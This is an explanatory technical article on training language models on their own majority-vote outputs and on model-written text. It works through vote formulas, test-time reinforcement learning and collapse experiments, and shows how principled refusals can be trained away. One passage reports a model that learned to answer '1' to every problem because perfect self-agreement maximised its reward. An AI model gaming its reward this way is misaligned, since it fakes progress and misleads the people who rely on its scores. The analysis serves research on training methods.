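# Training AI models on consensus outputs and the loss of minority behaviours

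## What is training on consensus outputs, and which behaviours count as minority ones?

Training on consensus outputs improves a language model without using answers from people. Developers put the same question to a model many times, take the most common answer (the consensus output), and train the model, or the next one, to produce it. A related practice is to train new models on text that earlier models wrote, often without any vote. Both practices save a great deal of human labour, but they can also change how often a model does things that it did only occasionally, or that only a few models did at all. Some of these behaviours may be worth keeping, such as giving an unusual but correct answer or refusing a request on ethical grounds. There is little evidence on ethical refusals. Most experiments measure accuracy in mathematics, the variety of a model's answers, or routine safety refusals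 in small models, so conclusions about ethical refusals are mostly inferred from these related cases.

### From a distribution of answers to training data

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The token probabilities together define a distribution over whole responses, p(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x. A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the response hardly varies. At higher temperatures, the same prompt produces different responses on different runs. For example, 100 runs might produce 85 attempts at a task and 15 refusals.

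A disposition is a model's tendency to act a certain way in a given kind of situation, measured as a frequency over many samples. It is a minority disposition if it appears in fewer than half of the samples on a prompt, or in fewer than half of the models in a population. A test at temperature zero will usually miss a disposition with a frequency of 15%.

Training changes these frequencies. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write out the two standard objectives. Supervised fine-tuning starts from an existing model with parameters θ and a set D of prompts x with desired responses y, and looks for the parameters that maximise Σ log p_θ(y | x) over the pairs in D. The model becomes more likely to give the responses in D and, because probabilities sum to one, less likely to give others. Reinforcement learning doesn't require desired responses. The model generates responses, a reward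 function scores them, and training maximises the expected score. A behaviour gets no direct support from supervised fine-tuning if it is missing from D, or from reinforcement learning if it earns no reward. Whether it then becomes rarer depends on how much training on other behaviours affects it.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another model or of a group. How much of a minority disposition the student picks up depends on what it copies. Classical distillation uses "soft targets", the teacher's probabilities for all the options. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) notes that these carry more information than the top answer alone. If refusal has a probability of 15%, a student that copies the probabilities learns about that 15%. A student that copies sampled text learns about it only to the extent that refusals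 appear in the sample, and one that copies only the most frequent answer learns nothing about it.

In self-training, the teacher and student are the same model or copies of one model. A pseudo-label is a training target that comes from a model instead of a person or an answer key. A successor is a model that learns from the outputs of an earlier model or population. Developers train some models this way. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a development process in which old models generated data for new ones and the datasets were then reused.

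### From voting on answers to training on votes

Consensus was first used to choose a model's answers, without any training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 reasoned solutions to each problem and returned the most frequent final answer. They expected correct solutions to agree with each other more often than incorrect ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting didn't change the model, so it was still just as likely to generate the outvoted answers.

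Later the same year, Huang and colleagues used majority voting to select training data. They sampled 32 solutions to each question, kept every solution that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned PaLM-540B on those. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses and tips 20%. Two sampled solutions give $108. A third omits the appetiser, gives $96 and is excluded from the data. The method doesn't check the majority answer against an answer key, and that answer is, in their words, "not necessarily a correct answer". GSM8K accuracy, measured with majority voting both before and after training, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The filter compares only final answers, so it can keep several different lines of reasoning if they all reach the majority answer.

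Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also trained the model against answers that lost the vote. For each problem, training raises the probability of the most-voted answer relative to the least-voted one. They gave more weight to pairs with a wide gap in votes, and in the first round on GSM8K they used only problems where the winning answer had at least half of the eight votes. Two rounds raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, from 41.2% to 63.9%, almost level with the 64.3% that the same model reached when trained with real answer keys.

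Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without the answers. For each question they sampled 64 responses, took the majority answer as the pseudo-label, and gave each response a reward of 1 if it matched and 0 if it did not. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. As Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average of its group. An outvoted response that gets a 0 among many 1s therefore counts as worse than average, and training makes it less likely.

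Three papers from 2026 address the risk that majority voting rewards a wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* criticises majority voting for discarding every minority path, whatever its quality. *What If Consensus Lies?* rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out others. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses an outside tool to check popular answers before rewarding them. These methods can help a correct answer that was outvoted, but they offer no obvious help to an outvoted refusal, because a refusal has no correct value for a tool to confirm.

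*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) uses the majority vote to build a teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that is given a solution with the majority answer. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on all of its own solutions, including outvoted ones, which the teacher can correct. Training on 83 competition problems raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on those problems from 66.0% to 76.5%, compared with 70.3% for TTRL.

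Like most related methods, this one still needs a final answer that software can extract. Voting has therefore been used largely for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where models rarely refuse on principle. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that requirement. It samples 64 translations or summaries of a text, converts each into a numerical representation of its meaning, groups them into clusters and keeps only the largest. It then trains the model to prefer the response closest to the others in that cluster over the one furthest away. A vote over meanings could treat refusals as another kind of response. If 10 of 64 responses to a request were refusals, the clustering would probably separate them from the rest and drop them before training. This is an inference from the procedure, since the experiments cover only translation and summarisation.

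Pres and colleagues argue for self-consistency as a general training goal, which would cover a model's reactions to differently worded requests as well as its repeated answers to one question. Consistency training is the broader term for any training that makes a model agree with itself across samples, prompts or formats. Yang and colleagues give an economic reason for the trend towards such training, which is that models now produce more work, and harder work, than people can judge. It is harder to establish how far the leading laboratories train their flagship models on votes. Apart from those on PaLM-540B, the published experiments use fairly small models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in the main TTRL results and 1 to 8 billion in semantic voting.

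### How much training text models now write

Model-written text produced without a vote is much better documented. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI, which prepared the data for the Trinity models, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled proportionally from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, models wrote about two-fifths of it. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text, so much of their substance came from people even though a model produced the wording.

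*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an open corpus for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) that consists entirely of synthetic text and grew from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic question answering, code review and code rewriting within a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens. Three reports are too few to estimate an industry average, but they show that training on model-written text is normal practice in 2026, at scales from a 600-million-parameter model upwards.

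Voting and plain copying put rare behaviours at risk in different ways. Voting is a form of selection because it favours some outputs over others. Plain copying doesn't favour any output, but each generation of models learns from a finite sample of the previous generation's outputs, so the frequency of each behaviour changes at random, which is called drift. Over generations, this copying can lead to model collapse, a degradation in which rare content tends to disappear first.

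### Three kinds of rarity

A behaviour can be rare among a model's samples on a single prompt. If a model refuses a task in 15 of 100 attempts, refusal will nearly always lose a vote on that prompt. Training on the samples without a vote would keep the refusal rate at about 15%, with some sampling variation.

A behaviour can also be rare only because the prompts that elicit it are rare. Suppose a model always refuses to falsify clinical trial records, and one request in 1,000 asks it to. The refusal is rare across all traffic, but it is not a minority disposition by the definition above, because a vote on that prompt would return it every time. It could still be lost if the training set contains no such prompt. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of including none, and a set of 83 mathematics problems certainly includes none. Whether the model keeps refusing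 then depends on the side effects of training on other prompts.

Finally, a behaviour can be consistent in a few models and absent from the rest. Suppose three models out of twenty always refuse a request and the others never do. Refusal wins the vote in those three models if each model's samples are counted separately, but loses if samples from all twenty are pooled. Pooled records also don't show how refusals are distributed across models. The overall refusal rate would be the same if all twenty models were identical and each refused 15% of the time, but then no model would refuse reliably.

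### Which refusals are principled

Losing some refusals does no harm. Suppose a property company asks its AI assistant to write a letter telling tenants that they have no right to contest an eviction, when they do. A principled refusal gives an ethical reason that applies to the case, such as that the letter would deceive people about their rights. A stock safety refusal is a formula triggered by a whole class of requests, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with legal matters". It also stops the letter, but for a reason unrelated to the tenants. An excessive refusal turns down something harmless, such as an ordinary reminder about late rent that contains the word "eviction". Stock refusals are often excessive too, because they ignore the details of the case. Developers have good reason to train excessive refusals away, and a vote that removed only those would be an improvement.

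A count of refusals does not distinguish principled refusals from stock ones or other kinds. One of the baselines in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* trains on pairs of responses in which, for example, the preferred one refuses and the other complies. The labels record whether the model refused, but not why. That is sensible for a test of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards), but it means that a change in the refusal rate is only indirect evidence about principled refusals. Voting could well affect the kinds of refusal differently. Stock refusals share their wording and would cluster tightly under a method like semantic voting, while principled ones cite the particulars of a case and might scatter. This is a guess, but an experiment could easily test it.

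### Twenty agents and their successor

Suppose the property company now runs 20 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. When asked to write the letter to the tenants, 3 agents always refuse on principle and 17 always comply. Each agent gets the request 100 times, and the company trains its next model on all 2,000 records, of which 300 are refusals and 1,700 are letters. The refusal rate is 15% across the pool, but either 0% or 100% for each agent.

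Ignoring differences of wording, let r be the successor's probability of refusing. The fine-tuning objective becomes 300 log r + 1,700 log(1 − r), which peaks where 300/r = 1,700/(1 − r), giving r = 0.15. Refusals are as frequent overall as before, and no vote has taken place, but they are no longer consistent. Someone whose request went to one of the three refusing agents could ask repeatedly without getting the letter. If the successor's responses are independent, it will write the letter within two attempts with probability 1 − 0.15², or about 98%.

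Small changes in how the company handles the records alter this result. If it first takes a vote across the agents, compliance wins by 17 to 3 and the successor learns from no refusals. The same happens without a vote if the company keeps only the records of completed tasks, because a refusal looks like a failure in a log. If instead each record includes the agent's standing instructions, and these differ between agents, the successor can learn to refuse reliably under three sets of instructions and comply under the other seventeen. These results assume an idealised learner. A real successor has habits from its earlier training and may refuse much more or less than 15% of the time.

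## How does a majority vote change the frequency of a behaviour?

When there are only two possible behaviours, a majority vote makes the less common one even rarer. Suppose the property company keeps training, starting from the successor that refuses to write the misleading letter in 15% of samples. For each request, it samples five responses, sorts them into refusals and letters, keeps one response from the majority, and trains the next model on the responses it kept. The refusal rate falls from 15% to about 2.7% after one round and to about 0.02% after a second.

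### The vote formula

Let p be the frequency of refusals and n the number of samples in each vote, an odd number so that there are no ties. If the samples are independent, a particular sequence of k refusals and n − k letters has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). There are C(n, k) such sequences, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Refusal wins when k is at least (n + 1)/2, so its probability of winning is

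W_n(p) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

The probability that a behaviour wins the majority vote is the upper tail of the binomial distribution. For five samples, it is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, where p is the behaviour's frequency before the vote. At p = 0.15, the three terms are 0.02438, 0.00215 and 0.00008, which total 0.0266. If the next model copies that frequency exactly, it refuses 2.66% of the time, and a second vote reduces the frequency to 0.00018, or about one refusal in 5,500 responses. For small p the first term dominates, so each round replaces p with roughly 10p³. A third round would leave about six refusals in 100 billion responses.

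A majority vote of three or more makes a behaviour rarer if its frequency p is below one half and more common if p is above one half. At p = 1/2 neither option has an advantage, so W_n(1/2) = 1/2. The slope of W_n(p) is n · C(n−1, (n−1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((n−1)/2), which increases as p goes from 0 to 1/2. The curve therefore bends upwards over this range and lies below the straight line W = p that joins its endpoints, so the vote lowers the behaviour's frequency. By symmetry, the vote raises frequencies above one half. If the successor refused 85% of the time, votes of five would raise that to 97.3%.

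Larger votes are harsher, as the formula shows for a single round:

| Samples per vote | Refusals start at 15% | Refusals start at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 15% | 45% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 40.7% |
| 11 | 0.27% | 36.7% |
| 21 | 0.007% | 32.1% |
| 63 | 3 in 100 billion | 21.2% |
| Always take the likeliest answer | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the limit as the vote grows larger, which is also the result of generating training data at temperature zero. A behaviour with a frequency just below one half declines slowly at first. With votes of five, a refusal rate of 45% falls to 40.7%, 32.9%, 20.4%, 6.1% and then 0.2% in successive models. A developer who compared only the first two models would see a drop of about four percentage points and might take it for noise.

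### Independent samples and exact copying

These numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that the samples are independent, which holds for repeated draws from one model on one prompt because the software makes each draw separately. It can fail when several models supply the samples. For example, three of the twenty agents always refuse. If each vote takes all five samples from one agent picked at random, the samples agree completely and refusal wins 15% of the votes, which is the same as its original frequency. If each vote takes one sample from each of five different agents, refusal wins only when all three refusing agents are among the five, which happens in 136 of the 15,504 possible groups, or 0.9%. The same records can therefore give either result, depending on how the company assembles its votes.

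The other assumption is that the next model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Real training can fall well short of this. Gkountouras and colleagues tested a base model on 83 competition problems. It got 66.0% of single samples right, while its majority answers were right on 83.1% of the problems, so a model that copied the votes exactly would have scored about 83%. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on a winning solution for each problem raised the score only to 67.4%, less than a tenth of the gain that exact copying would have produced.

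Longer training brings a model closer to matching the majority vote. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on labels drawn from its own samples, for 40 passes over 500 problems. The trained model solved about 90% of the problems that its initial majority vote had solved, along with some that the vote had missed. The fall from 15% to 2.7% is best read as showing the direction and possible size of a vote's effect. How much of that fall happens in one round depends on how hard the developer trains the model.

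The formula also gives an average over many votes. If the company held only one vote, its training data would contain either one refusal or one letter, with a 2.7% chance of a refusal.

### How a minority can win

The tipping point of one half applies to two options. With more than two, the winner needs only a plurality, or more votes than any other option. The company sorted its responses into refusals and letters, but it could have counted each version of the letter separately. Suppose the 15% of refusals all use the same wording and the other 85% of responses are spread evenly over ten versions of the letter, at 8.5% each. Refusal is then the most common response. In a vote of five, with ties broken at random, it wins 18.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% when all the letters counted as one option. As the number of responses in each vote increases, its chance of winning approaches 100%.

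A majority behaviour can also lose the vote if it is split among variants that are counted separately. If the model refused 60% of the time but gave six different reasons, each 10% of the time, and wrote a single standard letter the other 40%, the letter would win nearly every vote with many samples. Principled refusals may be especially likely to lose this way, because they probably vary more than stock ones.

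Voting works in mathematics partly because wrong answers split the vote. Mehrish and Vascon (2026) point out in *CoRE* that a model's errors often scatter across several answers. A correct answer with 30% of the samples can then beat wrong answers that together have 70%. When the errors concentrate on one answer, the correct answer loses.

Voting can also make a behaviour more common when it is rare overall, provided that it is dominant on the prompts where it occurs. The requests to falsify clinical trial records, for example, make up one request in 1,000. If the model refuses 80% of them, these refusals are only 0.08% of all responses, but they win 94.2% of votes of five on those prompts, and 99.8% after a second round. Voting therefore makes the refusals more common, as long as the training set includes such requests.

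The overall frequency of a behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of its frequency after a vote. A model that refuses 15% of the time on every prompt falls to 2.7%. One that always refuses on 15% of prompts and never on the others stays at 15%. A third model that refuses 60% of the time on a quarter of prompts and never on the others also has an overall rate of 15%, but voting raises it to 17.1%. An audit that reported only the average refusal rate would not distinguish these models.

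### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards the winners in each group of responses instead of keeping them as text to copy. If aᵢ is the final answer of response i and a* the most common answer in the group, the reward is

Rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = a*, and 0 otherwise.

GRPO, the training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how hard an update pushes the response's probability up or down. Suppose refusals counted as answers and 10 of a group's 64 responses were refusals. The average reward would be 54/64, or 0.84, and the standard deviation 0.36. Each letter would have an advantage of about +0.43 and each refusal about −2.32, so the update would push each refusal down more than five times as hard as it pushed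 each letter up.

The push disappears when all 64 responses agree, because every reward then equals the average. A group of 64 contains no refusals 53% of the time at a refusal rate of 1%, and 94% of the time at 0.1%. As a behaviour becomes rarer, fewer groups produce a push against it on that prompt.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, offer a proof of where such training ends. Let y* be the model's most probable answer to a prompt x, and π(y* | x) its probability. Their Proposition 1 states that under a majority-vote reward π(y* | x) converges to 1, whether or not y* is correct. The argument runs as follows. One step of gradient ascent with learning rate η changes log π(y* | x) by approximately

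η · π(y* | x) · ‖∇ log π(y* | x)‖²,

since every other answer earns a reward of zero and drops out of the sum. This quantity is never negative, so the log-probability rises at every step. It cannot exceed 0, the logarithm of 1, and the proof concludes that it converges to 0.

That conclusion needs one more step, because a rising sequence with an upper bound could also settle below the bound. The step is easy to supply in the simplified model that the proof uses, called a tabular policy, where each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. In that model, the gradient vanishes only as π(y* | x) approaches 1, so the updates can't shrink to zero any earlier.

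The other simplifications matter more. A real network shares its parameters across answers and prompts, so training on one prompt can raise or lower a behaviour on another. The proof relies on a first-order approximation, which is reasonable only for small steps. It also assumes that the winner of each sampled vote is the model's most probable answer. If a behaviour appears in 45% of answers, it still wins about 41% of five-sample votes, and the updates from those votes make it more frequent instead of less.

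The proof also omits the penalty that reinforcement learning usually imposes for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has weight λ and the winning answer stays the same, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the odds of each losing answer by e^(−1/λ). With λ = 1, a refusal rate of 15% would settle at about 6%. A strong enough penalty could therefore preserve a minority behaviour indefinitely, but Zhang and colleagues set the weight to 0.0001 in their own training runs, which would preserve almost none of it.

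Convergence in the limit is a poor guide to a training run of ordinary length. With two options, their expression implies that a rare losing answer fades slowly, with each halving of its frequency taking about twice as many steps as the one before. Repeated voting with exact copying, by contrast, cubes the frequency every round. Measurements also show partial narrowing. On the MATH benchmark, TTRL reduced the entropy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning from 0.150 to 0.065. Entropy here measures how varied the model's tokens are. Training on real answer keys reduced it further, to 0.033, so voting is not the only reward that narrows a model. However, Wang and colleagues recorded one collapsed run in which agreement approached 100% while almost all the labels were wrong.

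### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

A vote can return the wrong answer because the model usually gives the wrong answer, or because the particular samples were unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues separate these two errors for questions with two possible answers. They define the population majority as the answer that the model gives most often, which an unlimited number of samples would reveal. The sampled majority is the answer that wins in the m samples actually drawn. Let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the population majority. The probability U that the vote returns a wrong answer is then

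U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

When the population majority is right, U equals V, and the vote is wrong only if the sample is unlucky. When the population majority is wrong, U equals 1 − V, because only an unlucky sample can produce the right answer. Wang and colleagues also show that V is at most exp(−2m · gap²), where the gap is the distance between one half and the model's probability of answering correctly. V therefore shrinks exponentially as samples are added, but B does not change. As the number of samples grows, the error rate averaged over many prompts approaches the share of prompts on which the population majority is wrong.

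Suppose that refusing to write the letter to the tenants is the right response. The model complies 85% of the time, so the population majority is wrong and B = 1. With five samples, the vote favours refusal only 2.7% of the time (V) and is wrong the other 97.3% (U). The few votes that put refusals into the training data count as sampling errors. A developer who took more samples to make the labels more reliable would remove the only votes that supported refusal. The bound on V is loose here, at 29% against a true value of 2.7%, but it correctly shows V falling as the number of samples grows.

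Wang and colleagues' remedy targets the sampling error, because one generally can't tell from a model's own samples that its population majority is wrong. Their method measures a vote's reliability by the winner's share of the samples, and makes more cautious updates on prompts where the vote is fragmented. An 85% share looks reliable by that measure, so a refusal outvoted by 85 to 15 would get little protection. This conclusion about refusals is an inference, since their experiments cover mathematics and science questions.

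### What softer methods keep of the losing answers

Huang and colleagues' filter deletes the losing answers from the training data. TTRL uses them, but only as examples of what to make less likely. Two newer methods get more information from the same samples.

CoRE, Mehrish and Vascon's method, can select an answer with fewer votes. It treats the 64 responses as points in a network and links two of them only if they give the same final answer. A link is stronger when the two responses reason in similar words and when the model assigned high probability to the tokens of both, a measure of its confidence. Every response starts with equal weight. The algorithm then repeatedly shifts weight towards responses with strong links to others that already have weight, until the weights stop changing. The answer with the most weight becomes the pseudo-label.

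Because every response starts with equal weight, a larger group starts with more total weight. Suppose a correct group of n* responses with links of strength c* competes with a wrong group of m responses with links of strength c. Without the confidence adjustment, the correct group wins only if c*/c exceeds (m − 1)/(n* − 1). For 8 correct responses against 24 wrong ones, this threshold is about 3.3. Greater confidence in the correct group can lower the threshold, and the confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured lowers it to slightly below 1.

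CoRE's settings also limit how far similar reasoning alone can make up for having fewer votes. Link strengths before the confidence adjustment can range only from 0.55 to 1, so the ratio c*/c can't exceed about 1.8. For ten refusals to beat 54 letters, the ratio would have to be 5.9, or about 1.7 with the same help from confidence. A ratio of 1.7 is just possible if the refusals are nearly identical and the letters very diverse. If a refusal counted as an answer, CoRE would therefore be more likely to save a stock refusal from being outvoted than a principled one phrased differently each time. This too is an inference, since the experiments cover only mathematics and science.

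CoRE also gives each response a graded reward between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. The grade depends on the response's links to the group that carries the final weight, and it separates better from worse responses within that group. Responses with a different answer have no such links, so they earn zero once the weight has settled on one answer, as they do in TTRL. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority-vote TTRL, so changing which group wins made only a modest difference.

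In CANON, a method by Gkountouras and colleagues, a teacher that is given a majority solution guides the student. The student also trains on the responses that lost the vote. At each token of a losing response, the teacher's probabilities indicate how the teacher would have continued. Leaving out these responses lowered accuracy on the 83 competition problems by 3.5 points, so they carried useful information.

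CANON uses the text of the losing responses in training, but it doesn't preserve their share of the vote. The student learns to give a losing answer about as often as the teacher still gives it after reading the winning one. For the letter to the tenants, the teacher would read a finished letter as its reference solution. If it still refused 5% of the time, the student would learn to refuse at about that rate, however often it refused before. Nobody has tested this on refusals.

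On the competition problems, the average share of samples that gave the most common answer rose from 0.68 to 0.81 after one pass of CANON, so about a fifth of samples still gave other answers. The model also produced some new correct answers, as the proportion of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 85.5% to 90.4%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, that proportion fell slightly, from 74.2% to 73.7%. In mathematics, correcting a response that lost the vote can move the model towards a better answer, but when the losing response is a justified refusal, the same correction would move the model towards compliance.

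## When is the majority right, and what happens when it is wrong?

In mathematics, most answers that lose a vote are wrong, which is the best argument for training a model to stop giving them. When Zuo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition problems, its most common answer before training accounted for only 16.6% of its responses, so about 83% lost the vote. Rewards based on the vote matched rewards based on an answer key for 92% of responses. Correct answers that lost therefore made up at most 8% of all responses, so at least nine in ten losing responses were wrong.

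### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than an individual. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters make their errors independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. Its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

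According to the vote formula in the previous section, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters, 84.6% with 25, and 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and with 101 voters it is right 2% of the time. With more than two options, the correct one only needs to be more likely to be chosen than each of the others, as List and Goodin showed in *Epistemic Democracy* (2001).

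If a model's samples met both conditions on every question, its majority answers would be almost as good as an answer key, and developers could train on them without losing anything of value.

### What voting gained in mathematics

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of science questions, from 31.1% to 54.9%. The same average rose from 32.4% to 51.1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 26.8% to 35.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B had already had extensive training in reasoning, and TTRL still raised its score on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 69.2%.

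A model trained on majority-vote labels can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote, even though that vote supplies the first labels. Zuo and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy on one set of competition problems. Each round of training improved the model, and the improved model then produced better labels.

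TTRL also worked where most of the labels were wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer differs from the wrong label and so correctly gets no reward. This happens often when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a problem, three of them "12" and the other seven all different. The vote makes "12" the label and wrongly rewards three responses, but the other seven get a reward of zero, as they would have with an answer key.

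The majority vote may not explain the whole gain from TTRL, because some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest level of the MATH-500 benchmark but 36.3% on the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After TTRL, responses to those problems averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing for a reason other than difficulty, such as running past the token limit or not stating its answer in the expected form, and training may have fixed that.

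Qwen models can improve even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards from an answer key. Random rewards did little for models outside the Qwen family, so the Llama results are better evidence for voting than the Qwen results.

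Majority voting looks less effective when the model trains on a large general set of problems instead of the test questions themselves. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 competition problems and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. Majority-vote rewards raised accuracy from 38.0% to 42.2%, less than a third of the gain from training with an answer key, which raised it to 51.4%.

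Some of the shortfall came from correct answers that lost the vote. Yu and colleagues found that at least one of 64 samples was correct much more often than the majority answer was. Their method treats every sampled answer as a possible label, weighted by its votes, and penalises all the responses when agreement is very low. It reached 51.0%, almost level with training on the answer key. The method changes several things at once, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the minority answers, but the result suggests that a plain vote discards useful information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves that the vote's reward can't carry more information about whether a response is correct than the response itself does, though the theorem doesn't quantify how much is lost in practice.

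### How training on a wrong majority goes bad

The clearest record of a collapse is in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards, using 32 responses per problem, and tested it on three competition sets not used in training. They did this with each of three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems.

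At first, training on majority votes did about as well as training with an answer key. On all three training sets, the model's best accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy. But on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell steeply, while the model trained with an answer key kept improving. By step 1,200, the model trained on votes answered every problem with "1" and some incoherent text.

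This failure could not be seen from the reward, which jumped just as accuracy collapsed because a model that always answers "1" agrees with itself perfectly. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum possible reward. If a model can learn to do that more easily than it can learn mathematics, it is likely to do so with enough training.

An analysis that treats each prompt separately, like the one in the previous section, would not predict this collapse. "1" can't have been the most common answer to most competition problems before training, so an answer that was rare on most prompts became the most common on all of them. Prompts share the network's parameters, so training that rewards a behaviour on some prompts can spread it to others.

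Some training runs did not collapse. When the model trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon settled on one answer to each, so the rewards stopped varying and training changed almost nothing further. It also didn't collapse in three passes over the easiest third of DAPO, where about 90% of responses soon agreed with the majority. Training also stayed stable when the labels were fixed in advance using votes from the original model. This suggests that the collapse was caused by a feedback loop in which the changing model keeps rewriting its own labels. However, labels can still be wrong when training is stable. When Yu and colleagues used fixed labels in their own experiment, average accuracy was 43.1%, barely above the 42.2% from ordinary voting.

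However, small test sets are not always safe. In the collapsed run mentioned earlier, where a model came to agree with itself on wrong answers, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on only the 30 problems of AIME 2025. After 240 passes with 32 responses per problem, its accuracy had fallen from 0.8% to zero. The model had little accuracy to lose, but the run shows that agreement can rise to near its maximum without any improvement in correctness. All four training methods they tried collapsed on this combination of model and test.

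Their results on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, involve much larger losses:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | Training collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The three weakest models got worse and the two strongest got better, as the jury theorem would suggest. Five models are too few to locate the threshold between these outcomes, and it need not be one half when questions have up to ten options. The smallest model's final score of 10.9% is about what it would get by always choosing the same letter, so it may have collapsed like the model that always answered "1".

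Most of the results were better than these. TTRL improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark that Wang and colleagues tested, reduced it in four and collapsed in three. They scored each model at the end of training instead of at its best point, which is fairer because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

### False majorities and difficulty

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on AIME 2024, the hardest of its three benchmarks, than on MATH-500, the easiest. Zuo and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was wrong on 63% of AIME 2024 problems before training. Gains from training are also smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points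 on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest.

A check is also least able to change the result on difficult problems. In the tool-verification experiments, giving extra votes to responses that passed a check by computer code changed the winner on 12.87% of MATH-500 problems but only 5.40% of AIME 2024 problems. This is probably because few or none of the responses to the hardest problems contained the correct answer, so the extra votes had little or nothing to promote.

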